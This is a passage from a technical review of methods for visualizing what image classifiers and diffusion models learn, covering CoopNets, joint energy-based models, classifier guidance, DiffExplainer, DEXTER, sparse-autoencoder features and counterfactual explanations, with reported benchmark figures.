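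In real training the descriptor changes as well. Suppose the data have mean 5 and variance 1, and the descriptor's energy is k(Y − m)²/2, where it can learn both k and m. The descriptor stops changing once the revised numbers have the same mean and variance as the data. With the shortcut, a slope above zero stays constant only if the Langevin step no longer pulls the drafts together, which requires k = 0. Both networks can stop changing there, with drafts of variance 0.8 to which the Langevin noise adds the missing 0.2. Even in this simple case, then, good samples do not prove that the energy function is good. The revised numbers match the data perfectly, but the energy is flat and contains no information about which numbers are probable.

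Image models trained with the shortcut may still produce varied images. Xie and colleagues report that their training was stable and did not run into mode collapse. They compared the structure of random pairs of generated images and found that, on average over five object categories, CoopNets images differed from each other more than those from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. The Langevin noise was too small to have produced that variety. In the object experiments, pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and δ was 0.002, so the noise added over ten steps had a standard deviation of about 0.006. The differences must have come from the drafts or from the descriptor's gradient.

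### What the early experiments measured

Xie and colleagues published an expanded version in 2018 with tests on larger sets of images. One of these used ten ImageNet scene categories, including volcanoes, geysers and valleys, at 64 by 64 pixels. The Inception scores rose with the number of training images per category:

| Training method | 50 images | 300 images | 1,100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
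| CoopNets | 2.66 | 3.41 | 3.79 |
| DCGAN | 2.26 | 3.16 | 3.47 |
| Energy model with generator, unrevised samples | 2.44 | 2.42 | 3.15 |
| Generator alone | 1.72 | 2.32 | 2.61 |
| Descriptor alone | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.51 |

The lead over DCGAN at 1,100 images is modest, with reported uncertainties of 0.15 and 0.06. The last two rows are better evidence that cooperation helps. A generator that had to infer codes for real photographs did much worse, and a descriptor without a generator hardly improved with more data.

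The method in the third row comes from *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (Kim and Bengio, 2016), which also trains an energy function beside a generator but uses the generator's images without revising them. The generator must produce varied images with low energy, but entropy, the measure of variety, can't be computed exactly. MCMC teaching doesn't need the entropy because the noise in the chain supplies the randomness. The comparison favours revision, but the two methods differ in both updates, and the scores don't show which difference matters more.

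A second set of results uses the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of Inception's features for generated and real images. Lower values are better. In these results, "descriptor" refers to the revised images and "generator" to the drafts.

| Model | LSUN bedrooms | CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoopNets, descriptor | 35.42 | 16.65 | 33.61 |
| CoopNets, generator | 64.30 | 16.98 | 35.25 |
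| DCGAN | 70.40 | 21.40 | 37.70 |

According to the fixed-point argument, revising the generator's drafts would make no difference if the generator had matched the descriptor. The figures show that revision made almost no difference for the faces, at 128 by 128 pixels, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For the bedrooms, at 256 by 256 pixels, revision almost halved the distance, so the generator had not matched the descriptor. It may have lacked capacity or needed longer training. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues switched off the Langevin noise in the second half of training, which turns the chain into plain descent towards low energy.

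Eighty people also ranked images from CoopNets and three other models by how realistic they looked. CoopNets had the best average rank on all three collections, though only narrowly for bedrooms (1.70, against 1.91 for DCGAN).

Filling in missing parts of new photographs tests more directly whether a generator covers the full range of images. Xie and colleagues took 1,000 unseen pictures of faces, each 64 pixels wide, and covered a square in each one. They then searched for a code that reproduced the visible part and let the generator complete the rest. With a square 30 pixels wide, the average error per pixel was 0.115 of the pixel range for CoopNets and 0.211 for DCGAN. But simple interpolation from the surrounding pixels reached 0.120, so that task hardly required a face model. With a 50-pixel square, which hides most of the face, the errors were 0.136 for CoopNets and 0.164 for the best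 interpolation method. This suggests that the generator had learned something general about faces from the revised images.

### Combining cooperation with other training methods

Later, *CoopInit* (Zhao, Xie and Li, 2023) used the exchange of drafts and revisions only to start the training of a GAN. For a short initial period, the network that will become the discriminator serves as a descriptor, and Langevin steps revise the generator's images. Training then switches to the usual adversarial objective.

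The rationale for a cooperative start is that maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for missing a kind of image, whereas an adversarial generator can do well by producing only a few kinds convincingly. However, maximum likelihood also fills the space between kinds with blurred mixtures. In a two-dimensional example, an ordinary GAN collapsed, while one with a cooperative start covered the target distribution. Using both objectives at once worked badly, with an FID of about 35 on CIFAR-10.

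The switch matters for probing because it changes the role of the network D. In the cooperative stage, D outputs a negative energy, and images with low energy show what it has learned about the training set. In the adversarial stage, D only has to separate real images from those the generator currently produces, so a feature that both share equally doesn't help it, even if that feature is typical of photographs.

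Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood*, divided the task into six noise levels. Each level has its own energy function and its own initializer, which takes over the generator's job. Given an image x at the next higher noise level, the probability of a slightly cleaner image y is

log p(y|x) = f(y) − ‖y − x‖²/(2σ²) + constant

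where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise between two levels. The second term keeps y close to x. It removes most of the competing peaks, so the chain doesn't have to travel between a bedroom and a volcano. The initializer predicts y from x, 15 Langevin steps refine the prediction, and both models learn from the result as in CoopNets. To draw a new picture, the procedure starts with pure noise and works down through the levels.

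The initializer takes the noisy image itself as input, so there is no latent code to infer. Zhu and colleagues prefer this simple form partly because training is more stable. With this form, the model also has no short code of the kind that DGN-AM searches.

On CIFAR-10, the larger model by Zhu and colleagues had an FID of 3.68, compared with 33.61 for CoopNets. An earlier method with the same noise levels but no initializers needed 30 steps per level and had an FID of 9.58, while the smaller version of the new model had an FID of 4.31 with 15 steps. Not all of this improvement comes from cooperation, since they also changed the noise schedule and reduced the randomness of the training gradients. The images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were only 32 pixels wide, and generation still required Langevin steps.

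Zhu and colleagues also tested the energy separately from the samples, which matters if a poor energy function can still produce good samples. They trained the model on CIFAR-10 and used its energy to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from others. They measured the chance that the energy ranks a random CIFAR-10 image as more typical than a random image from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.84 for pictures of faces and 0.78 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The energy was clearly not flat, but it misranked about one in five pairs for CIFAR-100.

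Two methods from 2026 address the weak points of the original algorithm. *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026) trains an energy model and a generator on several types of data at once, and adds a third network that learns to infer codes. Langevin steps then refine the inferred codes, so training no longer relies on the draft's code. Better starting codes also make the refinement more effective. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) replaces the generator with a denoising autoencoder. Sampling first lowers the energy of an image, then passes the image through the autoencoder to make it more realistic, and then lowers the energy again. The autoencoder trains on images that the energy model has produced, so it learns to correct that model's errors. PPGN's frozen encoder and generator, by contrast,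 can't adapt to the network under study.

### Reading a classifier as an energy function

The chains in CoopNets follow the descriptor's energy, and a frozen classifier such as CaffeNet has no part in the training, so the images are evidence only about the descriptor's own features. *A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families* (2018), a review of discriminative, descriptive and generative models, notes earlier work that used a generator to visualize a trained classifier. That method requires passing the image through the classifier under study, as DGN-AM does. A descriptor could also serve as the prior in a PPGN-style sampler.

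A more direct idea is to use the classifier's own logits as the function f. *A Theory of Generative ConvNet* gives a condition under which this is exact. Suppose that one of the classes, class 1, consists of white noise and that its logit is fixed at zero. Bayes' rule gives

p(Y|c) / p(Y|1) = [p(c|Y) / p(1|Y)] × [p(1) / p(c)]

With a softmax classifier, the ratio p(c|Y)/p(1|Y) is exp[S_c(Y)]. Since p(Y|1) is the white-noise distribution p₀,

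p(Y|c) ∝ exp[S_c(Y)] p₀(Y)

This is the descriptor's formula with the logit of class c in place of f. A classifier that gave correct probabilities for every image, including noise, would therefore contain a complete model of each class.

CaffeNet has no class for white noise, and adding one probably wouldn't help much. Photographs are so much smoother than noise that a few simple features could separate them, so the classifier would probably learn little more about what makes a photograph realistic. CoopNets compare real images with revised images, which are much harder to reject than noise because they improve along with the descriptor. Kim and Bengio similarly describe their energy function as a classifier that separates real examples from generated ones.

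Without a base class, ordinary training leaves the logits partly undetermined, because adding the same number to all logits for an image doesn't change any class probability. For two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. But if exp(S_c) measures how probable the image is, the second pair makes that image about 22,000 times as probable as the first. The added number can be different for every image, so two classifiers could agree on the label of every image and still define very different distributions of images.

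The same freedom affects activation maximization. If c(Y) is the amount added to every logit, the gradient of a single logit includes the gradient of c(Y), which may lead the search to images unrelated to how the classifier separates its classes. In the log-softmax, c(Y) cancels and so doesn't affect the gradient. This is another reason to use the log-softmax when the goal is to find images that the classifier assigns to a class.

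### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, turned this freedom to use. They let the logits define the joint probability of an image and a label,

p(x, y) = exp(S_y(x)) / Z

and summed over the labels to get an energy for the image alone:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax. The architecture and the way of classifying stay the same. What changes is the training, which maximizes

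log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual classifier objective. The second determines the overall level of the logits and requires the same comparison between real images and Langevin samples as training a descriptor does. Such a network is called a joint energy-based model (JEM).

Grathwohl and colleagues repeated a test that earlier researchers had used on ordinary classifiers. They started from noise and searched for images that a CIFAR-10 network would label "car" with a probability above 0.9. With an ordinary classifier, the search produced unstructured noise, known as fooling images. With a classifier trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs, it produced images that had some structure but still looked unrealistic. With the JEM, the images showed features of cars and of natural images, although the search used no generator or hand-made prior. This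 result supports the old explanation that fooling images arise because a classifier doesn't learn p(x), the distribution of images.

The JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Most of that loss came from removing batch normalization, a common training aid. That change alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%. A version that modelled each class separately, which is closer to the formula with the base class, reached only 30.1%. In that version, each class has its own unknown constant, so the logits no longer give reliable class probabilities.

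The JEM's energy was a less convincing measure of how typical an image is. When Grathwohl and colleagues used it to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, it ranked a random pair correctly 67% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary classifier's highest class probability. For pictures of faces, the energy did better, with 75% against the classifier's 62%. An energy function can evidently keep a search away from static and still be wrong about large groups of images.

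Each update used 20 Langevin steps, mostly continuing chains from a store of 10,000 earlier images. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the correct value for the step size was about 1.4, so the procedure, like PPGN's, was closer to a search than to true sampling. The reported Inception score of 8.76 came from the tenth of the images with the highest class probabilities, and the score without that selection was about 7.8. Training regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with a lower learning rate or stronger regularization.

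Later versions are more stable and need less compute, but according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), they either keep the sampling loop or replace it with an adversarially trained generator, and researchers have tested them almost exclusively on images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) compared energies across several kinds of classifier. JEMs gave generated images energies close to those of real photographs. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly to cause a wrong label, gave altered and unaltered photographs similar energies. The paper's own method trains a network to align the energies of real, altered and generated images. Comparing the energies of real and generated images is a useful check for probing, because samples with much lower energy than any photograph would be exaggerations rather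 than typical examples.

A JEM's images can't substitute for those of an ordinary classifier. In the "car" test, two networks with similar architectures and accuracies gave different results: one produced a recognizable object and the other produced static, because only the first had learned to model the images. Training a frozen classifier further to get better pictures would replace the network the researcher wanted to study. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) makes this difference measurable by varying the balance between log p(x) and log p(y|x) in JEMs while keeping the architecture, size and training data fixed. Samples from such a series could show which features a network learns from classification alone and which appear because it also has to model the images.

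## Diffusion models as the image prior

If the classifier stays unchanged, the prior has to come from another network. Diffusion models turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps. They have been strong candidates since *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) got better images from them than from GANs. Like PPGN's learned priors, diffusion models estimate the score by removing noise, but at many noise levels instead of one.

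### Adding and removing noise

For each time step t, a fixed schedule mixes a photograph x₀ with standard normal noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often the thousandth, where almost nothing of the photograph remains. Each round of training draws a random photograph, time step and noise, and adjusts a network ε_θ to predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖². Since the network receives the time step as an input, one set of weights works for every noise level, and the score follows directly:

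∇log p(x_t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

To draw a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At every step, the network predicts the noise. The sampler then removes a little of it and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

A PPGN prior requires choosing between heavy and light noise, whereas a diffusion model avoids this choice by using many noise levels. Sampling starts with heavy noise, which blurs the distribution so that it has few separate peaks where the sampler could get stuck, and reaches light noise only when the image is close to a plausible photograph.

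Running hundreds of steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion therefore first trains an autoencoder, then adds and removes noise in its codes, and a decoder turns the final code into an image. Stable Diffusion does this with a text prompt as an additional input. The prompt is encoded by part of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions, and the resulting vectors influence the denoiser at every step. The autoencoder's codes are small grids that keep the layout of the image. Codes like these produced repeated fragments in DGN-AM, but here the denoiser has learned which patches belong together.

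### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol steered their diffusion model with a classifier, adding its gradient to the score:

∇log[p(x_t) p(y|x_t)^s] = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) + s ∇log p(y|x_t)

The scale s sets the weight of the classifier, as the ratio ε₂/ε₁ does in a PPGN. One step goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the mean μ and the variance Σ of the slightly cleaner image.
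2. The classifier computes g, the gradient of the log probability of the chosen class.
3. The sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ + sΣg and variance Σ.

The shift is that simple because the steps are small enough that log p(y|x) is nearly linear over each one. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean.

So each step contains a prior, a classifier and noise, like a step in a PPGN. Unlike in a PPGN, the noise has the size that the theory requires, and the chain passes through each noise level once.

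The scale made a large difference for ImageNet images 256 pixels wide. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in the Inception network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

| Scale s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

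At a scale of 1, which is correct in theory, the classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50% for the requested class, but the images didn't look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and a request for Welsh corgis produced recognizable corgis. But recall, which measures variety, fell by about a third.

With a scale s above 1, the sampler also only approximates the distribution p(x₀)p(y|x₀)^s of clean images. Adding noise to that distribution gives a density that contains the average of p(y|x₀)^s over the clean images that could have produced x_t, while the sampler averages p(y|x₀) first and then raises the result to the power s. The two agree only for s = 1. As with a PPGN, the share of puppies among the guided corgis is therefore not a property of the classifier.

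*Classifier-free guidance*, now a common alternative to classifier guidance, gets its class information from the diffusion model, so there is no classifier to probe. The paper that introduced it, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), compares classifier guidance to an adversarial attack because each step changes the image to raise a classifier's score. Only the diffusion prior keeps these changes from producing a fooling image.

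### Classifiers trained on clean images

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their own classifiers on noisy images, using the same noise schedule as the diffusion model. The classifiers people want to study, such as CaffeNet, have usually been trained only on clean photographs. That training did not determine their output for an image that is nine tenths noise, so their gradients there could point in any direction. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* concludes that plugging in an existing classifier is generally impossible, and *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the guiding classifier as needing separate training on noisy inputs.

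Training a better classifier for guidance does not help an investigator study the original one, because the resulting images are evidence only about the new classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) trained a classifier that takes the time step as an input and resists small, deliberate changes to its images, and people clearly preferred the pictures it produced when used for guidance.

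A common remedy keeps the frozen classifier and gives it a cleaner input. At any time step, rearranging the mixing formula turns the predicted noise into a predicted clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The classifier evaluates x̂₀, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the denoiser to x_t:

∇log p(y|x̂₀) = (∂x̂₀/∂x_t)ᵀ ∂log p(y|x̂₀)/∂x̂₀

This is the calculation from DGN-AM with the denoiser in the generator's place.

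The prediction is poor when the noise is heavy, partly because the formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. This factor is one third at ᾱ_t = 0.9, but about ten at ᾱ_t = 0.01.

Second, even a perfect denoiser predicts the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t. Suppose again that every "image" is a single number, with half of them equal to −1 and half equal to 1. The best prediction is then

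x̂₀ = tanh(√ᾱ_t x_t / (1 − ᾱ_t))

With ᾱ_t = 0.9 and x_t = 0.95, the denoised estimate is almost exactly 1. With ᾱ_t = 0.01 and x_t = 0.5, it is 0.05, which never occurs in the data. If a classifier gives a label to 1 with probability 0.99 and to −1 with probability 0.01, it should guide the sampler with the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely 1 and −1 are given x_t. Here that is about 0.52. But the classifier's output at 0.05 depends on how it happens to behave between the values it was trained on. For photographs, the equivalent of 0.05 is a blurred mixture of many pictures.

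Noise hides fine detail before it hides layout, so the sampler tends to set the layout in the noisiest steps, when the frozen classifier's gradient is least reliable. Using the classifier only in later steps avoids the unreliable gradients, but the diffusion model then determines the layout without the classifier's guidance.

### Searching for a prompt

Another solution is to let the diffusion model finish and give the classifier only the final image. The search then has to change something that controls the whole run. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, chose the text prompt. With e for the prompt's vectors and z for the starting noise, their method looks for

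e* = argmax [average over z of log p(y|G(z, e))]

where G includes all the denoising steps and the decoder. The vectors don't have to correspond to words, which makes this a soft prompt. Every step of the search uses fresh noise, because with fixed noise the prompt adapts to that one starting point and loses the ability to give varied images. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, so the researchers used a faster version of the model that needs fewer than ten.

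For CaffeNet's "bee" unit, DiffExplainer generated flowers without a bee, whereas DGN-AM generates bees. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer generated the flag of the United States. Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM can hide such biases because its generator can only produce images like its training photographs. This is possible, but the "bee" unit may simply respond to both bees and flowers. Stable Diffusion also has a training set, though a much larger one, and DGN-AM still showed the ocean before the swimming trunks. Running CaffeNet on photographs of flowers without bees would be a more direct test.

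The method's results also depend on the random start, and some searches end in unclear images. In a study with 100 computer science students, its images averaged 3.08 out of 5 for resembling the part of a photograph that excites a unit. Images from an older method, which changes the pixels of a real photograph, averaged 2.40.

### DEXTER

A soft prompt can't be read, only drawn. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, made the search end in actual words. It starts from a sentence with blanks, "a picture of a … with … and …", which has six blanks in its longer form. Each step then works as follows:

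1. BERT, a frozen language model trained to fill in missing words, receives the sentence with one extra vector of 768 numbers in front of it. This vector is all that the search changes.
2. BERT computes a logit for each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary, for every blank. A randomized form of softmax picks one word per blank in a way that still lets gradients through.
3. A fixed table converts the words to CLIP's vocabulary. Words without a counterpart become zeros, so the search learns to avoid them.
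4. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence in four denoising steps.
5. The target network responds to the image. The loss is −log p(y|x) for a class and minus the activation for a hidden unit, and backpropagation carries its gradient all the way back to the vector.

In early experiments, so little of the gradient passed through this path that the search stalled. The researchers therefore added a memory that stores, for each blank, the word with the lowest average loss so far. A second loss term rewards BERT for choosing that word again. They use the average because a single image might give a word a low loss by chance.

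The memory was essential. With six blanks, the classifier assigned on average 11.8% of images to the intended class without it and 75.4% with it. It is unclear how much the classifier's gradient still contributes. The memory needs only the classifier's scores, so DEXTER might work largely by trying words and keeping those that score well, much as XDream does with codes. A run with the memory alone would settle this, and could show whether the method works when the gradient is unavailable, as with a classifier on someone else's server.

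#### Do the prompts activate the classifier?

The main tests used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its inputs. The gradients of such robust classifiers agree better with human perception than those of ordinary ones, so this was a favourable choice.

The 30 test classes came from Salient ImageNet, in which people labelled the five most important units for each class as core (part of the object) or spurious (usually background). In 15 classes all five units were core, and in the other 15 all five were spurious. For each class, Stable Diffusion generated 100 images from each kind of prompt. The table shows the average percentage that the classifier assigned to the class.

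| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Caption of DiffExplainer's images | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For core classes, ten minutes of optimization did almost no better than typing the class name. The benefit is in the spurious classes, where the object alone is often not enough and the search finds words for the surroundings. The benefit varies a lot across these classes, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. The third row is also not a fair test of DiffExplainer, because captions lose much of what a soft prompt can represent.

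To check whether the search depends on its starting word, Carnemolla and colleagues put a misleading one into the memory, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The results were about the same as before. In an ordinary run for "patio", the stored word changed from "head" through "tree", "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". So the search can recover from a bad first guess. The researchers take this as evidence that Stable Diffusion's biases don't distort the result either. But the search can replace a starting word, whereas anything Stable Diffusion habitually draws next to a tiger stays in every image.

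DEXTER's images also scored higher than DGN-AM's (0.96 against 0.57) on an automatic measure of how much an image resembles a good photo of the class. This measure can be misleading for probing, because a picture of snow that the classifier labels "dogsled" would score badly even though it reveals more about the classifier than a picture of a sled.

#### From images to a written report

To explain a class in writing, DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini describes each image in a sentence. A second instance of the same model, which receives the sentences but not the images, then writes a report on what the classifier relies on and whether it is biased.

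Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on two classifiers that separate faces aged 20 to 29 from faces aged 50 to 59. One was trained on balanced data, the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. All four published reports lean towards the correct conclusion. But the one on the younger group lists skin tone and idealized facial features before a "slight focus" on men, which was the bias the researchers had introduced. The captioning instructions may explain this, because they call for the ethnicity and age of any person in the picture.

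A hundred paid online workers rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. They knew from the question beforehand whether the training data were skewed, and how, so their ratings show that the reports fit a known answer, but not that a reader without that answer could have found the bias.

In a further test, a language model picked the main visual cue from the reports on each of the 30 ImageNet classes, and the researchers added that cue to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The share of images assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It rose for 20 classes and fell for three, and it fell most for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. The researchers conclude that the cues are real features of the classifier's decisions, but some may only have helped Stable Diffusion understand the request. For example, "space bar" rose from 6 to 57 images out of 100, and without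 the cue, Stable Diffusion might well have shown a bar in outer space.

#### Finding biases in known datasets

The most convincing results come from two datasets with known biases. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. DEXTER's four words for the water bird class were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and for land birds "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", all of which describe the background rather than the bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men, the words for "blond" included "woman" and "girl".

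The researchers then used CLIP to compare the training images with these words, separated out the images that went against the bias, and trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 91.3% on CelebA. The same training with the true group labels reached 89.9% and 90.0%, so the words were about as useful as those labels.

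Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER data-free. Finding the words does require only the classifier, but sorting and retraining need the dataset. A classifier with two classes also has to assign a picture of an empty lake to one of them, so the words show which class it favors when there is no bird. The improvement after retraining is better evidence that the background also affected its predictions when a bird was present.

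### What a search through words can miss

Anyone can read a word like "lake" and think of a test for it, and a program can compare the word with thousands of photographs. A researcher can also restrict the question by fixing part of the prompt, as DiffExplainer does with "a texture of". *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) goes further by having a vision-language model prepare a hierarchy of concepts, which the method then uses to explain a classifier's decisions. The method requires no training, but its explanations can't include cues missing from the hierarchy.

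DEXTER has a milder form of the same limit. Many units respond to something without a short name, such as an edge at a certain angle or the two dark windows that excited AlexNet's unit 196. Online workers compared each method's images with the image regions that excite a unit. They more often found similar shapes, textures and colours in DiffExplainer's images, and similar objects and settings in DEXTER's. We would expect this if DiffExplainer's soft prompts can reach points between the words.

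The image model sets a second limit. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) lists wrong counts, colours that leak from one object to another and ignored negations among the common failures of text-to-image models. If a unit responds to exactly three birds, or to a road without cars, even the right prompt may not produce the right picture.

### Sparse-autoencoder features as targets

So far the targets have been single units. A unit often responds to several unrelated things, and its preferred image may then be a muddle even with a perfect prior. A sparse autoencoder offers different targets. It takes all the activations of one layer, a, turns them into a list of features, f, and reconstructs the activations from the list. Its loss has two parts:

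L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

Here â is the reconstruction. The second term of the loss penalizes having many features active at once, so each input should need only a few. Ideally each feature then represents one thing, although the loss doesn't guarantee this. These autoencoders work on a layer's activations and are not used to generate images.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Each feature is a weighted sum of units, so activation maximization works as before, except that the gradient passes through one more layer. Flovik used no generator and instead started the search from random pixels, penalizing large pixel values and total variation and randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image. For the "golf ball" feature, circular shapes appeared first, then the ball's dimpled texture.

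Such an image is crude compared with anything from Stable Diffusion, but its dimples can't have come from a learned prior. The evidence that the features matter comes from suppressing them. Flovik reduced the weights of the final layer in proportion to a feature's share in each unit. Suppressing the "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and hardly affected the other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but not on churches, a difference that a preferred image of the feature could not have revealed. Churches were apparently unaffected because the network has other ways to recognize them.

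### Looking inside the diffusion model

A diffusion model also has features that nobody chose. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximization to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. Their method, latent visualization by optimization (LVO), uses gradient ascent to change the latent code that goes into the denoiser so that it activates a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the denoiser's layers.

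The same feature can be active at different time steps for different reasons, but a thousand images per feature would be too many to interpret. The researchers ran the model on its training images and counted how often each feature was among the 20 most active at each time step. For each feature, they then made images at up to three peaks in this count, spaced at least 100 steps apart.

Here the noisy-input problem is the other way round. The denoiser has learned from noisy codes, so a clean code at a middle time step is unfamiliar. LVO can add the right amount of noise before each pass,

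z_noisy = √ᾱ_t z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

with fresh ε every time. Surprisingly, this didn't clearly help. Some images improved, others got worse, and the researchers made each image both ways and kept the one that looked better.

The starting point mattered far more. Every search in the comparison that started from random noise ended in noise. LVO therefore first generates an image while steering the model, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations, and starts the search from that image's code. The feature therefore helps make the starting image, which could make the method circular, but in the main examples the steered images were mostly plain grey areas or vague strokes, so the recognizable content came from the search.

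LVO uses two kinds of regularization to keep the image legible. The first reduces fine static by using methods from pixel search, such as jitter and total variation, and by weakening the high frequencies in the gradient. The second is specific to latent codes. The decoder was trained on codes with values mostly between −3 and 3, and it produces garish, overexposed pictures outside that range. One term penalizes values beyond these limits, and another keeps the mean of the code near zero and its standard deviation near one. With stronger settings, the image for one feature changed from a muddy texture to cables, which also appeared in the training images that activated the feature.

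The best example is a feature whose most activating training images have no object or texture in common. LVO drew coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right at all three time steps, and on a second look the training images do share a diagonal composition. DEXTER would have trouble finding this feature, because filling a blank with a noun specifies little about composition. Visualising another feature produced human figures at two of its three peaks. The feature responded most strongly at the peak where it was least often active, so the activation count is only a rough guide to the best time step.

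For comparison, Szokalski and Modrzejewski also made images for single units of the same layer. One image was a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and that unit's training images showed several kinds of animal. They attribute the contrast to the sparse autoencoder, which probably explains much of it, but they also used different penalties and a different steering strength for the two kinds of target. They suggest that the searches on single units found adversarial patterns, since the jumble reached an activation of 14.3, when the normal range is 3 to 5. But the diagonal strokes reached 10.6, when the normal range is 3 to 4, so both images are exaggerations. All these judgements were by eye and cover one layer of one model.

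LVO shows what activates a feature, but a feature can be easy to activate without having much influence on the finished picture. *DifFRACT* studies this influence in FLUX.1, a more recent text-to-image model. Mazur and colleagues trace which earlier features contribute to a chosen one, rather than generating its preferred images. They then strengthen or suppress those earlier features during generation. In ten of these experiments, people compared the pictures with and without the change, not knowing which was which.

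## Images that flip a decision, and images a network treats as the same

Comparing images with and without a change can also show what a classifier relies on. Suppose a search for the image that most strongly activates the "bee" unit produces a flower. The flower evidently activates the unit, but the result doesn't show whether a photograph of a bee on a flower would lose the label "bee" if the flower were removed, or whether the flower's colour matters. Answering these questions requires starting from a given image and finding which changes alter the classifier's decision and which hardly affect the network.

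### The smallest change that alters the label

A counterfactual image is a minimally changed version of an image that receives a different classification. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three requirements: the classifier gives the new class a high probability, the image looks natural, and it stays close to the original. With f for the classifier and c for the new class, the search looks for

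x* = argmin d(x, x′), where f(x′) = c and x′ is realistic

Here d measures the distance between the original image x and a candidate x′. Without the distance term, any photograph of a dog would count as a counterfactual for a photograph of a cat, even if the two differed in almost every way. If the candidate didn't also have to be realistic, the search would tend to find adversarial examples, whose changes are too faint for people to interpret.

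A larger change can be more informative than the smallest one that flips a decision. Suppose a classifier labels a face "blond" as long as the score 5 − 2a − b is positive, where a is the darkness of the hair and b the thickness of a beard. For a face with a = b = 0, the shortest route to the boundary darkens the hair and adds some beard at the same time, raising a by 2 and b by 1, a distance of about 2.24. Changing the hair alone takes a step of 2.5, and changing the beard alone takes 5. These single changes are larger, but they reveal two separate features. If no beard in the data is thicker than 3, though, a beard alone can't flip the label of this face.

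A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the classifier should be using a feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a classifier for smiling faces. In a true counterfactual, the mouth changes so that the person smiles, while in a false one, the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque. The false counterfactual is more useful for finding faults in the classifier.

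### StylEx: training a generator around the classifier

StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, converts its latent code into a long list of style coordinates, and changing one coordinate often changes one visible feature. But a GAN that learns only to imitate photographs may leave out the details that matter to a particular classifier. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) therefore included the frozen classifier C in the generator's training. Their method, StylEx, processes each training photograph x as follows:

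1. An encoder turns x into a latent code.
2. StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x) to the code and converts the result into style coordinates.
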